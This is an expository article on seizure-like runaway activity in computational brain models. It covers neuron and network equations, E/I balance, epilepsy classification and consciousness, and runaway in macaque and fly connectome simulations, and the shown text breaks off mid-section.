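# Seizure-like activity in simulated brains and what it might feel like

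## Seizures, simulated networks and the question of experience

In a simulated brain, which is a computer model of many connected neurons, a seizure-like state is a period of runaway activity that resembles an epileptic seizure in its rhythm, spread or time course. Neuroscientists build these models to study how brains work and fail, and some hope eventually to make a working copy of a whole brain. Large models can be hard to keep stable because firing in one group of neurons can trigger firing in others, and activity rises across the model if inhibition does not contain it. In people, a seizure may involve convulsions or a few seconds of blankness. Some patients have nothing to report, while others describe terror or bliss. Describing what a seizure-like state might feel like to a simulated brain, if it feels like anything, requires terms from both computational neuroscience and epilepsy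 medicine.

### Neurons, spikes and wiring

A neuron is a cell that maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. When enough input pushes that voltage past a critical value, the cell sends out an electrical pulse, called a spike, that lasts about a millisecond. A given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information is in whether and when they occur. Spikes affect other neurons at junctions called synapses, making the receiving neuron more likely to fire if the synapse is excitatory and less likely if it is inhibitory.

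The standard cheap model of all this is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The derivation in Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a textbook chapter, treats the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, alongside a resistor, through which the charge slowly leaks away. That gives one equation:

$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -[u(t) - u_{rest}] + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u$ is the membrane voltage, $u_{rest}$ the value it settles to without input, $I(t)$ the incoming current, $R$ the membrane's resistance, and $\tau_m$ a time constant of around 10 milliseconds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to rest. The second is the input, which is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The equation does not produce spikes by itself, so modelers add a rule that when $u$ reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets $u$ to a lower value.

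Because of the leak, weak inputs that arrive far apart fade before they can add up, while the same inputs arriving within a few milliseconds of one another may push the neuron over threshold, which makes synchronized input unusually effective. The equation also sets no upper limit on the firing rate. If the voltage returns to rest after each spike and the time constant is 10 milliseconds, a steady current 1.5 times the minimum needed for firing produces a spike about every 11 milliseconds. A current ten times the minimum produces one about every millisecond, a rate that almost no real neuron could sustain. Modelers usually add a short recovery time after each spike during which the cell cannot fire again, so a model neuron's maximum firing rate is often a value the modeler chose.

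A network also needs wiring. A connectome maps which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how researchers make one. They fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick, image the sections with an electron microscope, and trace the neurons with software. People then correct the tracing. At the time of the report, complete maps existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece was a cubic millimeter of visual cortex.

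Electron microscopy also shows little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit across the synapse, or which ion channels line the membrane. These molecular details set the strength of synapses and the excitability of cells, which determine whether inhibition can control excitation. Anyone who turns a connectome into a running network has to estimate these properties from other sources.

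Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built such a network for the adult fly brain out of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neurons, depending on which transmitter an earlier analysis had predicted for the sending neuron. The size of the change is proportional to the number of synapses, and one free parameter sets the change per synapse for the entire brain. Unlike a living brain, the model is inactive until it receives outside input.

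### Simulation and emulation

Does a model like that count as a copy of a fly's brain? Zanichelli and colleagues use Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it may produce them in a different way. An emulation produces the same outputs because it implements the target's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

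Nobody knows yet how detailed the "chosen level" must be for a copy to be faithful. It might have to include neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave), the non-neuronal cells called glia, or the state of individual molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard this as a matter for experiment. They propose a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", using seven scales that include the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons covered, and how far connections can change with use. A model that meets this standard is only a candidate, since its match to the animal is measured separately. When they rated existing models on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all of them. The networks in which researchers have observed runaway activity are therefore at best partial emulations, and the emulation whose feelings are in question is still hypothetical.

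The distinction also affects how to interpret runaway firing. A faithful emulation of the brain of someone with epilepsy should have seizures for the same reasons the patient does. In a cruder model, the same burst of activity may simply come from a poor estimate of synaptic strength.

Zanichelli and colleagues do not address the ethics of emulation or whether an emulation would be conscious. Their definitions also leave the question of consciousness open, because one can accept that a program reproduces a brain's causal dynamics and still deny that it feels anything.

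### What counts as a seizure

*Epileptic seizures and epilepsy* (2005) gives definitions agreed by the International League Against Epilepsy, the main professional body in the field, and the International Bureau for Epilepsy. A person has an epileptic seizure when neurons in the brain fire abnormally, either too much or in synchrony, and this briefly produces signs or symptoms. Epilepsy is a brain disorder involving an enduring predisposition to seizures, and the term applies only after at least one seizure.

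A model network can have excessive or synchronous activity. Signs and symptoms are harder to establish, because observers see signs and patients report symptoms, and most simulated networks have neither a body nor speech. The closest clinical parallel is probably the electrographic seizure, in which the EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, has an unmistakable seizure pattern but the patient shows and reports nothing. Doctors often record these seizures in critically ill people (Beniczky, Tatum and colleagues, 2022, *Seizure semiology*), but the League's seizure classification leaves them out. "Seizure-like" is therefore the safer term for what happens in a model.

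Neurologists call the period during a seizure *ictal*, the recovery period afterward *postictal*, and the time between seizures *interictal*. Some patients have a prodrome, such as agitation or a vague odd sensation, which can begin hours or days before a seizure. Under the League's definition, quoted in *Relationships between pre‐, post‐, and inter‐ictal psychiatric symptoms in patients with epilepsy*, the prodrome signals a coming seizure but is not part of it. An aura is part of the seizure and consists of the subjective symptoms at its onset. Some seizures consist only of an aura.

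An account of what a seizure is like should include the recovery, which often lasts far longer than the seizure itself. *Breaking the seizure cycle*, a paper by Belgian experts, gives 5 to 30 minutes as the typical length of the postictal state in children after a convulsive seizure, with confusion, drowsiness, headache and nausea. In adults it can last from minutes to several days, and *Postictal status and clinical variables in adults with epilepsy* reports that the accompanying slowing or depression of the EEG can last up to 24 hours.

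### The 2025 classification

The League revised its list of seizure types in 2025. *Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same four main classes but reduces the number of seizure types from 63 in the 2017 edition to 21. A working group of 37 experts required a two-thirds majority for each change.

| Main class | What belongs in it | How consciousness enters |
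|---|---|---|
| Focal | Seizures that originate in networks limited to one hemisphere; they may later spread to the other | Clinicians record it as preserved or impaired; a focal-to-bilateral tonic-clonic seizure ends in complete loss |
| Generalized | Seizures that arise within networks spanning both hemispheres and rapidly engage them | Absence and generalized tonic-clonic seizures impair it by definition |
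| Unknown whether focal or generalized | Seizures with some information available, but too little to choose | Preserved or impaired, as for focal seizures |
| Unclassified | Events that are surely epileptic, with no further information | No subdivision |

The two best-known types of generalized seizure are very different. *A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical absence seizure as a blank stare with a median length of 7 seconds, after which the person immediately resumes what they were doing. A generalized tonic-clonic seizure, in which the body stiffens and then jerks, has a median length of 80 seconds. The definition of "generalized" expressly excludes involvement of the entire cortex, so a model in which almost every neuron fires at its maximum rate has no exact counterpart in the table.

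The most contested change was to the term used to classify focal seizures. In 1981 the League sorted them by whether they impaired consciousness. In 2017 it switched to "awareness", which translated badly into several languages and took no account of whether the patient could react. The 2025 version goes back to "consciousness" and ties it to two checks. *Awareness* means that the person can later recall what happened during the seizure. *Responsiveness* means that the person can react normally during it, which staff test with spoken questions and simple movements. If only one of the two is known and it is impaired, clinicians classify the seizure as impairing consciousness. If both are known and they disagree, the practical guide calls for careful judgment, because memory loss, paralysis or loss of language can each look like impaired consciousness.

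These are working rules, meant partly for deciding such things as who may safely drive, and the label can mislead anyone who takes it literally. One example in the position paper is a 25-year-old woman whose seizures begin with 30 seconds of an intense feeling that familiar music is playing. She can hear people talking but cannot understand them, and she does not react when someone speaks to her or touches her. Beniczky and colleagues classify this as a focal impaired consciousness seizure, even though she is clearly having an experience and can describe it afterward.

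The system treats what she felt only as a "descriptor", an extra detail that does not determine the seizure type. The emotional descriptors include fear, anxiety, anger, sadness, guilt, mirth and bliss, and there is also an entry for an "indescribable aura". It makes sense to rank these descriptors low in a clinic because they do not guide the choice of medication, but they matter more than almost anything else on the form for understanding what a seizure is like.

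### Level and contents

The woman who heard music was awake, in some sense, and her experience was odd. The first point concerns her level of consciousness, and the second concerns its contents. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* defines the level as the degree to which someone is conscious, from alert and attentive through drowsy to unconscious, and the contents as what the person subjectively experiences at a given moment. A person with a toothache and a person enjoying a tune can have the same level of consciousness but very different contents. Illness can also affect the two differently. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have periods of wakefulness but give no sign of experiencing anything.

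Johanson, Valli and Revonsuo (2011), in *How to Assess Ictal Consciousness?*, consider the level and contents of consciousness well suited to describing seizures, and Cavanna and Ali (2011), in *Epilepsy*, use them to classify seizures. In their rough classification, generalized seizures leave minimal responsiveness and minimal experience, while focal seizures disturb consciousness more selectively. A questionnaire called the Ictal Consciousness Inventory scores patients' seizures on both level and contents. Its items on contents cover dreamlike feelings, hallucinations, déjà vu, the sense that another person is present, and how good or bad the emotions feel.

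Neither the level nor the contents of consciousness fits neatly on a single scale. In *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, Páleník (2024) objects that "contents" cannot be one scale, since a questionnaire that adds déjà vu to hallucinations is summing different kinds of thing. The idea of levels has critics too. In the psychedelic state, an example from the same review, perception and imagination may become richer while attention and volition get worse, and it is unclear whether the person is more or less conscious than usual. Level and contents are still useful as separate questions, as long as neither is reduced to a single number.

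For a simulated brain in a seizure-like state, the two questions are whether it experiences anything and, if so, what that experience is like. Human cases leave several possibilities open. The state might resemble the height of a tonic-clonic seizure, with no one conscious to suffer it. It might resemble an aura of fear in a person who is fully awake, or begin that way and become like a tonic-clonic seizure. Clinical checks are little help in deciding between these, because a network without speech cannot answer questions during the episode or report afterwards what it remembers. The evidence has to come from comparing the network's activity (which cells fire, in what rhythm and how widely) with recordings and reports from patients.

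All of this assumes that an emulation could be conscious, which philosophers and neuroscientists dispute. Some think experience depends on a system's causal organization, so a good enough copy would have it whatever the copy is made of. Others think it depends on living tissue, or on the physical structure of the machine, so a perfect model of a brain would not feel fear, just as a model of a storm does not make the computer wet. The clinical evidence can therefore only help us judge what an emulation would probably feel during uncontrolled activity if it can feel anything.

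## How excitation runs away in a recurrent network

The simplest network that can run away is a group of excitatory neurons connected to one another. A spike in one neuron makes spikes in others more likely, and some of those spikes excite the first neuron in turn. Neuroscientists call a network with such loops recurrent. Whether a burst of firing grows or dies out depends on how much of it the loops feed back, and a single equation gives the threshold between the two.

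### One excitatory population

The equation ignores individual voltages and follows the population's average firing rate, $r$:

$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + F(wr + I)$$

Here $I$ is input from outside and $w$ is the strength of the recurrent connections, so $wr$ is the input the population supplies to itself. The gain function $F$ gives the rate at which the neurons would settle if their total input stayed constant. The $-r$ term makes firing decay when nothing sustains it, and the time constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the firing rate changes. *Neural Rate Models*, a teaching text by Gu, Li and colleagues, uses an S-shaped gain function. Weak input produces almost no firing because most neurons stay below threshold, firing rises steeply as stronger input recruits them, and the curve flattens as they approach their maximum rate.

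A fixed point is a rate $r^*$ at which nothing changes, so that $r^* = F(wr^* + I)$. To find out whether the network stays there, nudge the rate by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The recurrent input changes by $w\varepsilon$ and the output of $F$ by about $wF'\varepsilon$, where $F'$ is the slope of the gain function at that point. That leaves

$$\tau \frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} \approx (wF' - 1)\,\varepsilon$$

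The quantity $wF'$ is the loop gain, the extra firing that the loop returns for each extra spike per second. The nudge shrinks away if the gain is below 1, which makes the fixed point stable, and grows exponentially if the gain is above 1. On a graph of $F(wr+I)$ against $r$, fixed points are where the curve crosses the diagonal, and they are stable if the curve's slope there is below 1.

Take a population with a maximum rate of 100 spikes per second, $w = 1$, and

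$$F(x) = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-(x-50)/10}}$$

With no outside input, the curve crosses the diagonal at about 0.7, 50 and 99.3 spikes per second. The loop gain is 0.07 at the two outer points and 2.5 at the middle one, so the population can stay almost silent or fire near its maximum indefinitely, a property called bistability. If the population starts at 49, it falls back to 0.7, but if it starts at 51, it climbs to 99.3. The starting rates that lead to a stable state form that state's basin of attraction, so the basin of the low state is every rate below 50.

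Outside input moves the watershed:

| External input $I$ | Low resting rate | Threshold for runaway | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 50 | 99.3 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 22.8 | 99.8 |
| 18 | 9.8 | 12.9 | 99.9 |
| 19 | none | none | 99.9 |

The resting rate is a poor guide to how close the network is to running away. Between $I = 0$ and $I = 15$ it rises by less than 4 spikes per second, but the push needed to start a runaway drops from about 49 to 18. At $I \approx 18.1$ the resting point and the threshold meet, at a rate of about 11.3, and both disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. Beyond that, the rate goes to nearly 100 without any push. The rise is slow at first. At $I = 19$, the rate increases by less than 1 spike per second per time constant as it passes 10, and later by up to 37.

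Removing the extra input does not end the high activity. The high state is still stable at $I = 0$ and disappears only when $I$ falls below about $-18.1$, which requires inhibition from outside the population. A brief disturbance can therefore leave the network in the high state permanently. Real seizures end because of slow processes that this equation leaves out.

Random fluctuations in the input can also start a runaway. Gu and colleagues fed randomly fluctuating input into a bistable population for one simulated second, and its rate jumped back and forth between the two stable states. But in the example above, when $I = 18$, noise has to raise the rate by only 3 spikes per second to start a runaway and would have to lower it by 87 to undo one.

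Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons also produce bistability, so it doesn't depend on assuming an S-shaped curve. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome*, trace it to the combination of the firing threshold and the leak, which bends the gain curve so that it crosses the diagonal more than once. In their model, a recovery time of 2 milliseconds caps firing at 500 spikes per second. If a simulated population is too quiet compared with the animal, the obvious remedy is to give it more input, but they point out that this shrinks the basin of the low state. They propose weakening particular excitatory loops at the same time, so that the resting rate rises while the threshold between the low and high states stays where it was.

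### Excitation held in balance

Beurle found in 1956 that networks of excitatory units tend toward all of them firing or none, and Ashby and co-workers proved a version of this in 1962, as Gewaltig recounts in *Self-sustained activity, bursts, and variability in recurrent networks*. The result didn't match real brains, which spend most of their time at moderate firing rates. In 1963, Griffith added inhibitory neurons and found a stable intermediate state, but only in networks where each neuron has few inputs.

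Cortical neurons have thousands of inputs, yet they fire irregularly. *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky, 1996) explains how both can be true. Suppose a neuron has 1,600 excitatory synapses, and each spike moves it one fortieth of the way to threshold. If each synapse delivers about one spike within the time over which the neuron adds up its input, the total is 40 times what the neuron needs to fire. Inhibition of nearly the same size cancels most of this input, leaving the random variation in the number of arriving spikes. For 1,600 independent inputs, that variation is around 40 spikes, which is enough to bring the neuron to threshold. The neuron therefore fires when chance favors excitation, which happens at irregular times.

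Nobody has to tune the cancellation by hand. Because the excitatory and inhibitory totals are both so large, the two populations can settle at moderate rates only where the totals nearly cancel:

$$W_{EE}\,r_E - W_{EI}\,r_I + I_E \approx 0$$
$$W_{IE}\,r_E - W_{II}\,r_I + I_I \approx 0$$

The $W$ terms are total connection strengths, with the receiving population named first, and $r_E$ and $r_I$ are the excitatory and inhibitory rates. If excitation rises slightly above balance, it drives the inhibitory neurons harder, and they reduce it. With the right ratios of connection strengths, this correction works across a wide range of settings. Because the equations are linear, the population's response to outside input is close to linear, even though each neuron's response is strongly nonlinear. In their longer 1998 paper, *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits*, van Vreeswijk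 and Sompolinsky describe the internal input as strong negative feedback, which lets the network follow changes faster than any single cell could.

"Chaotic" in that title refers to individual spikes, not to runaway excitation. Switching the state of one neuron in the paper's network soon changes which neurons are active throughout it, but average firing rates stay the same. The chaos may not be essential, since *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (2013) presents networks that fire just as irregularly but have stable dynamics.

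Brunel (2000), in *Dynamics of Sparsely Connected Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Spiking Neurons*, worked out what happens when balance fails in a network of integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron gets four excitatory connections for every inhibitory one, and each inhibitory synapse is $g$ times as strong as an excitatory one. The average input to a neuron is then proportional to

$$\nu_{ext} + \nu\left(1 - \frac{g}{4}\right)$$

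where $\nu_{ext}$ is the rate of the external inputs and $\nu$ the rate of the network itself. The bracket does the work that $w$ did in the one-population model. When $g$ is below 4 it is positive, and the network excites itself. With strong external input the only steady state is then close to saturation. For the values Brunel used, with a ceiling of 500 spikes per second, the formula for this state gives 475 at $g = 3$, almost regardless of the external input. With weak external input, there is also a nearly silent state, separated from the saturated one by an unstable intermediate rate, just as in the worked example. Once $g$ passes 4, the saturated state gives way to low, irregular firing. The switch is smooth on paper but gets more abrupt as the number of connections per neuron grows.

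Brunel also distinguished four regimes by whether the network's total activity is steady or rhythmic and whether single neurons fire at regular intervals:

| Regime | Whole network | Single neurons | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous regular | A few clusters, each firing almost as one | Clocklike | $g$ below 4, nearly identical synaptic delays |
| Asynchronous regular | Steady | Almost clocklike | $g$ below 4, widely spread delays |
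| Asynchronous irregular | Steady | Irregular, at low rates | $g$ above 4, moderate external input |
| Synchronous irregular | Rhythmic | Irregular, slower than the network's rhythm | $g$ above 4, weak or strong external input |

Researchers usually compare the third regime with the waking cortex. In the fourth, inhibition dominates and the network still oscillates, so balance does not guarantee normal activity. Bi, di Volo and Torcini (2021), in *Asynchronous and coherent dynamics in balanced excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks*, likewise found collective oscillations and coherent chaos in balanced networks whose neurons differ in their number of connections.

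Recordings from living brains fit the general idea. Dehghani, Peyrache and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Balance of Excitation and Inhibition in Human and Monkey Neocortex*, separated probable excitatory cells from probable inhibitory ones and found that the two groups' activity rose and fell together in waking and in sleep. This match broke down in all six seizures they examined, which came from two patients. In one seizure the inhibitory cells were at first the more active group, contrary to what the simple theory would suggest. Six seizures is a small sample, and the recordings don't show whether the imbalance caused the seizures or resulted from them.

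### Networks that need inhibition to stay stable

A network may be quiet because its excitatory loops are weak, or because inhibition is restraining loops that would otherwise run away. The second kind is called an inhibition-stabilized network. Wu and Miller (2026), in *Inter-regional interactions uncouple within-region inhibition stabilization and paradoxical responses*, define it with the same test as before: the excitatory loop gain is above 1 when the inhibitory neurons are held at a fixed rate, but the circuit is stable when they can respond.

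With one excitatory and one inhibitory population, stability takes two conditions. Write $a$ for the excitatory loop gain, $b$ for the strength with which inhibitory neurons inhibit one another, and $c$ for the strength of the loop that runs from excitatory to inhibitory neurons and back. Then

$$c > (a-1)(1+b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{a-1}{\tau_E} < \frac{1+b}{\tau_I}$$

The first condition requires inhibition to be strong enough, and the second requires it to be fast enough, where $\tau_E$ and $\tau_I$ are the response times of the excitatory and inhibitory populations. If $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, then $c$ must exceed 2 and $\tau_I$ must be less than $2\tau_E$. A model with every synaptic strength right can still be unstable if its inhibition is too slow.

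When the inhibitory neurons in an inhibition-stabilized network are stimulated, they soon fire less than before. The stimulation first makes them fire more, which quiets the excitatory neurons. The inhibitory neurons then lose more recurrent excitation than the stimulation adds. Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020), in *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*, tested this in awake mice whose inhibitory neurons fired in response to blue light. In the visual cortex, the light made 91% of the inhibitory neurons they identified fire less, after a brief increase that peaked at 7 milliseconds. The mice were looking at a blank gray screen, so the effect did not depend on strong visual input. The motor and somatosensory cortex gave similar results.

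Sanzeni and colleagues explain why the experiment is still needed even though cortex has seizures when it loses inhibition. A network could be inhibition-stabilized only in some states, and those could be the states that produce the seizures.

In Wu and Miller's later models, excitation that leaves a region and returns through another can produce the paradoxical slowing in a region whose own loops are weak, or abolish it in a region whose loops are strong. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the mouse data which region holds the unstable loop. This matters less for the question of runaway, because Wu and Miller also show that if a stable network responds paradoxically when one inhibitory population is stimulated, the rest of the network would be unstable if that population stopped responding. On this evidence, only active inhibition normally keeps excitation in the mouse cortex in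 check, and the same would be true of an accurate copy.

### Joining balanced networks together

A single balanced network lacks the bistability of a purely excitatory one. Its response curve slopes downward, as Schuecker and colleagues note, because extra firing brings in more inhibition than excitation, and a downward curve can cross the diagonal only once. But two balanced networks that excite each other strongly enough are bistable together.

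Two networks that are each stable alone can run away when they excite each other. As a rough example, suppose each network has a net loop gain of $-0.5$, so that an extra spike per second inside it leads to a reduction of half a spike per second. Let each extra spike per second in one network raise the other's rate by $k$. If both rates rise by a small amount $\varepsilon$, each network gets back $(k - 0.5)\,\varepsilon$, and the pair runs away once $k$ passes 1.5. Both effects get stronger as the gain curve gets steeper. The pair may therefore stay quiet at low rates, where the curve is shallow, until a push moves it onto the steep part and the two networks drive each other up.

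Runaway excitation is a risk in large brain models because most long-range connections in the cortex are excitatory, while inhibition acts mainly nearby. Each added region brings new excitatory loops. In one of Wu and Miller's simulations, two regions were each stable even without responsive inhibition, but excitatory connections between them made their combined excitatory network unstable, so local inhibition was needed to stabilize it. Long-range excitation of the other region's inhibitory neurons has the opposite effect, so stability depends on which cells the connections reach as well as how many connections there are. Schuecker and colleagues found the same bistability at a much larger scale in a model of the macaque's visual cortex.

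Uneven wiring can also upset the balance inside a single region. Chakraborty and Morrison (2025), in *Excitation-inhibition balance in cortical networks with heterogeneous cluster sizes and its applications*, simulated 4,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory neurons, with the excitatory ones grouped into densely connected clusters. The network stayed balanced when the clusters were similar in size. When the sizes varied widely, the same connection settings made the largest cluster hyperactive and nearly silenced most of the small ones. The average firing rate of the whole network could therefore look normal while one cluster is running away. Weakening the synapses from neurons in large clusters, in proportion to cluster size, restored balance but eliminated the spontaneous synchronized firing that had made the clustered network interesting. A partial correction brought some of that firing back.

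### When learning strengthens the loop

So far the synapses have kept a fixed strength, but many synapses in the brain change with use. In the best-known pattern, Hebbian plasticity, connections between neurons that fire together get stronger. Stronger connections make the neurons fire together more, which strengthens the connections again. In the worked example with $I = 15$, the low state exists only while $w$ is below about 1.32, so learning that strengthens the recurrent synapses by a third would push the network out of the low state with no change in its input.

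Brains have homeostatic processes that counteract runaway excitation by returning firing rates toward a target. *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales* (Zenke and Gerstner, 2017) describes the classic experiment, in which a chemical disturbance changed the firing rates of cultured neurons, and the neurons returned to their normal rates over the next 24 hours by rescaling their synapses. Hebbian changes can take hold in seconds to minutes, so a correction that takes a day may come long after the network has run away.

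A simple learning rule by Oja makes the timing problem concrete. For a synapse of strength $w$ with input rate $x$ and output rate $y$,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\,(xy - wy^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first term is Hebbian growth. The second weakens the synapse, and since it depends on the square of the output it always catches up in the end. Zenke and Gerstner replaced the current output in the second term with a running average, which is closer to what a cell could measure. When the averaging time was a tenth of the learning time ($1/\eta$), the weakening term still responded quickly enough to count as rapid control. When it was twice the learning time, the firing rate began to oscillate.

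Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013), in *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, simulated recurrent networks with a learning rule fitted to experiments. The networks stayed stable only if the homeostatic process detected changes in firing within seconds to minutes. Zenke and Gerstner think any such time limit could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, because so much depends on the choice of model, but probably not by 100. If a one-minute limit were too short by a factor of 10, the correct limit would be ten minutes, still well short of the hours that synaptic scaling takes.

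Living brains learn all the time without constant seizures, so something must stop learning from driving runaway excitation. Zenke and Gerstner suggest fast processes that weaken a neuron's other synapses when it fires too much. *Presynaptic inhibition rapidly stabilises recurrent excitation in the face of plasticity* proposes inhibition that acts on the sending side of the synapse. *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* questions the premise that plasticity is always switched on, since brains regulate when synapses may change. If that is right, the models exaggerate the problem. Programmers can more crudely let synapses change only while the network's own activity is off, an approach that *Unsupervised Learning of Persistent and Sequential Activity* traces to early memory models. This prevents learning from driving a runaway, but an emulation that could not learn while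 active would lack much of what a brain does.

### Where the activity ends up

A network that has left its normal state can end up in several different conditions, and the average firing rate alone is often not enough to distinguish them. If the average is 50 spikes per second, every neuron might be firing steadily at that rate, or all of them might be alternating between bursts at 100 spikes per second and silences of equal length.

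In the saturated state, each neuron fires again almost as soon as it recovers from its last spike, so its spikes are evenly spaced. Brunel's excitation-dominated networks reach this state, and so does any network of simple model neurons in which nothing stops the rise in firing. Real neurons could seldom reach it, because a cell driven that hard may go into depolarization block and stop spiking.

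The one-population equation cannot produce synchronous bursting. With constant input, each value of $r$ gives only one direction of change, so the rate can never rise through a value and later fall back through it. Bursting requires a process that lags behind the firing and then stops it, such as strong but slow inhibition, synapses that weaken with use, or cells that become less excitable as they fire. Of all the outcomes, synchronous bursting looks most like a seizure on an EEG, because large numbers of neurons start and stop together.

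Gewaltig's simulations ended in self-sustained irregular firing, which is easy to mistake for healthy activity. Brunel's low-activity network falls silent when its external input stops, but after Gewaltig strengthened 1% of its connections, it kept firing without that input at about 26 spikes per second for as long as the simulation ran. A short pulse to a small fraction of the neurons was enough to start it. Activity either died within milliseconds or lasted for many seconds or minutes, with little in between. Inhibition still works in this state and the neurons fire far below their maximum rate, so "runaway" doesn't describe it well. But the network cannot return to rest on its own, and its firing rate is well above the 5 to 10 spikes per second that Gewaltig gives for spontaneous activity in mammals.

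Silence is a stable state in many of the same networks. A disturbance that is too weak dies out, and in some networks so does one that is too strong. In a simplified model with few, powerful synapses, Gewaltig found both an ignition point and a shut-off point. If too many neurons fire at once, the inhibitory ones suppress nearly all firing in the next step, and without external input the activity cannot restart.

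## Runaway activity in large brain simulations

A small change in input can trigger runaway activity in a large brain model. In a simulation of macaque visual cortex, increasing the input to two layers by a few percent drove almost every population of neurons to firing rates that no living cortex could sustain. Fly and rat models have also shown runaway activity or synchronized bursts, for different reasons. A recent model of mouse cortex was stable from the start.

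### Macaque: two silent layers

*Full-density multi-scale account of structure and dynamics of macaque visual cortex* (Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of all 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex. Each area is modeled as a patch of one square millimeter with up to four layers, each containing an excitatory and an inhibitory population of neurons. The whole model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Much of the wiring comes from tracing experiments, in which anatomists inject a dye into one area and count the labeled neurons in others. The team estimated unmeasured connections from regularities such as the steep decline of connection density with distance. Random spike trains replaced input from the rest of the brain.

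With the original settings, the upper layers fired at plausible rates, but the excitatory neurons in layers 5 and 6 were almost silent. Schuecker and colleagues, who analyzed the same model, give averages of 0.09 spikes per second in layer 5 and 0.00002 in layer 6. The layer 6 rate amounts to one spike per neuron every 14 hours. Neurons in these layers are active in living animals, so the team increased the random input to the simulated ones.

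Raising the input to layers 5 and 6 by a few percent pushed the model into its high-activity state. According to the equations for the average firing rates, the tipping point is an increase of about 0.77% for layer 5 and slightly more for layer 6. Below that point, a network that starts silent settles at low rates. Above it, rates rise in nearly every population in every area until the neurons fire at regular intervals, close to the maximum of 500 spikes per second set by their recovery time. Resting rates in real cortex are roughly 0.1 to 30 spikes per second. Schmidt and colleagues found that at some settings, the network's own random fluctuations were enough to push it into the high-activity state.

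Turning the input back down would have silenced the deep layers again, so Schuecker and colleagues weakened selected excitatory loops instead. To choose the loops, they used the rate equations to find the threshold between the low and high states, an unstable balance point involving all the populations. At such a point, one pattern of activity grows while the others shrink, and the populations most active in the growing pattern belong to the loops that need weakening. The team found four such points and corrected the wiring for each in turn.

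The first round mainly weakened the excitatory loops between two areas at the front of the brain, the frontal eye field and area 46. It changed the number of inputs to a population by only 2.3% on average. The later rounds affected more areas and mostly weakened connections from layer 5. After all four rounds, the average change was 11.3%, and the low state persisted when input increased by up to 15%. The new wiring was stable enough for the team to also weaken the inhibitory synapses, from 16 times the strength of excitatory ones to 11 times. With 12.5% more input to layer 5, its excitatory neurons then fired 3.0 spikes per second and those in layer 6 fired 0.4, while the rate in every population stayed between 0.05 and 30 spikes per second.

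The original wiring may have been wrong, since the changes were small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Connection probabilities inside areas changed by 9% on average, while measurements of them vary by about 30% between experiments. The procedure removed 35 of the model's 603 connections, and 83% of those rested on a single tracer injection, compared with 59% of connections in general. The data for layer 5, where much of the instability arose, included only two reconstructed excitatory cells. Schuecker and colleagues also offer another explanation. The frontal eye field and area 46 have links to parts of the cortex outside the model, and the influence of those parts may keep them stable in the animal. If so, the original connection strengths may have been right, and the changes compensate for the missing influence. New anatomical work or a larger model could show which explanation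 is correct.

The repaired network was stable, but its areas hardly affected one another. Schmidt and colleagues therefore made the long-range synapses onto excitatory neurons 1.9 times as strong, and those onto inhibitory neurons 3.8 times as strong to keep the balance. Irregular bursts of up to several seconds then traveled between areas, and the pattern of interaction between areas came to resemble the one seen in brain scans of resting monkeys. Neurons fired an average of 14.6 spikes per second overall. A burst that spreads across the cortex therefore does not by itself show that a model has run away.

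### Fly: a weak smell that never fades

The macaque team had to estimate much of the wiring. A fly connectome removes most of that guesswork, but modelers still have to guess what each connection does.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect's version of a spinal cord) into a network of 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They took every parameter value from Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model and fitted none, to find out how much of the fly's behavior follows from wiring alone.

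Smells enter the network through receptor neurons, which excite projection neurons in the antennal lobe. Projection neurons pass the signal to about 4,500 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, where flies form memories of odors. In a living fly, an odor activates only 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells. In the model, each of two test odors activated 68% of them, and the two odors shared 90% of their most active cells.

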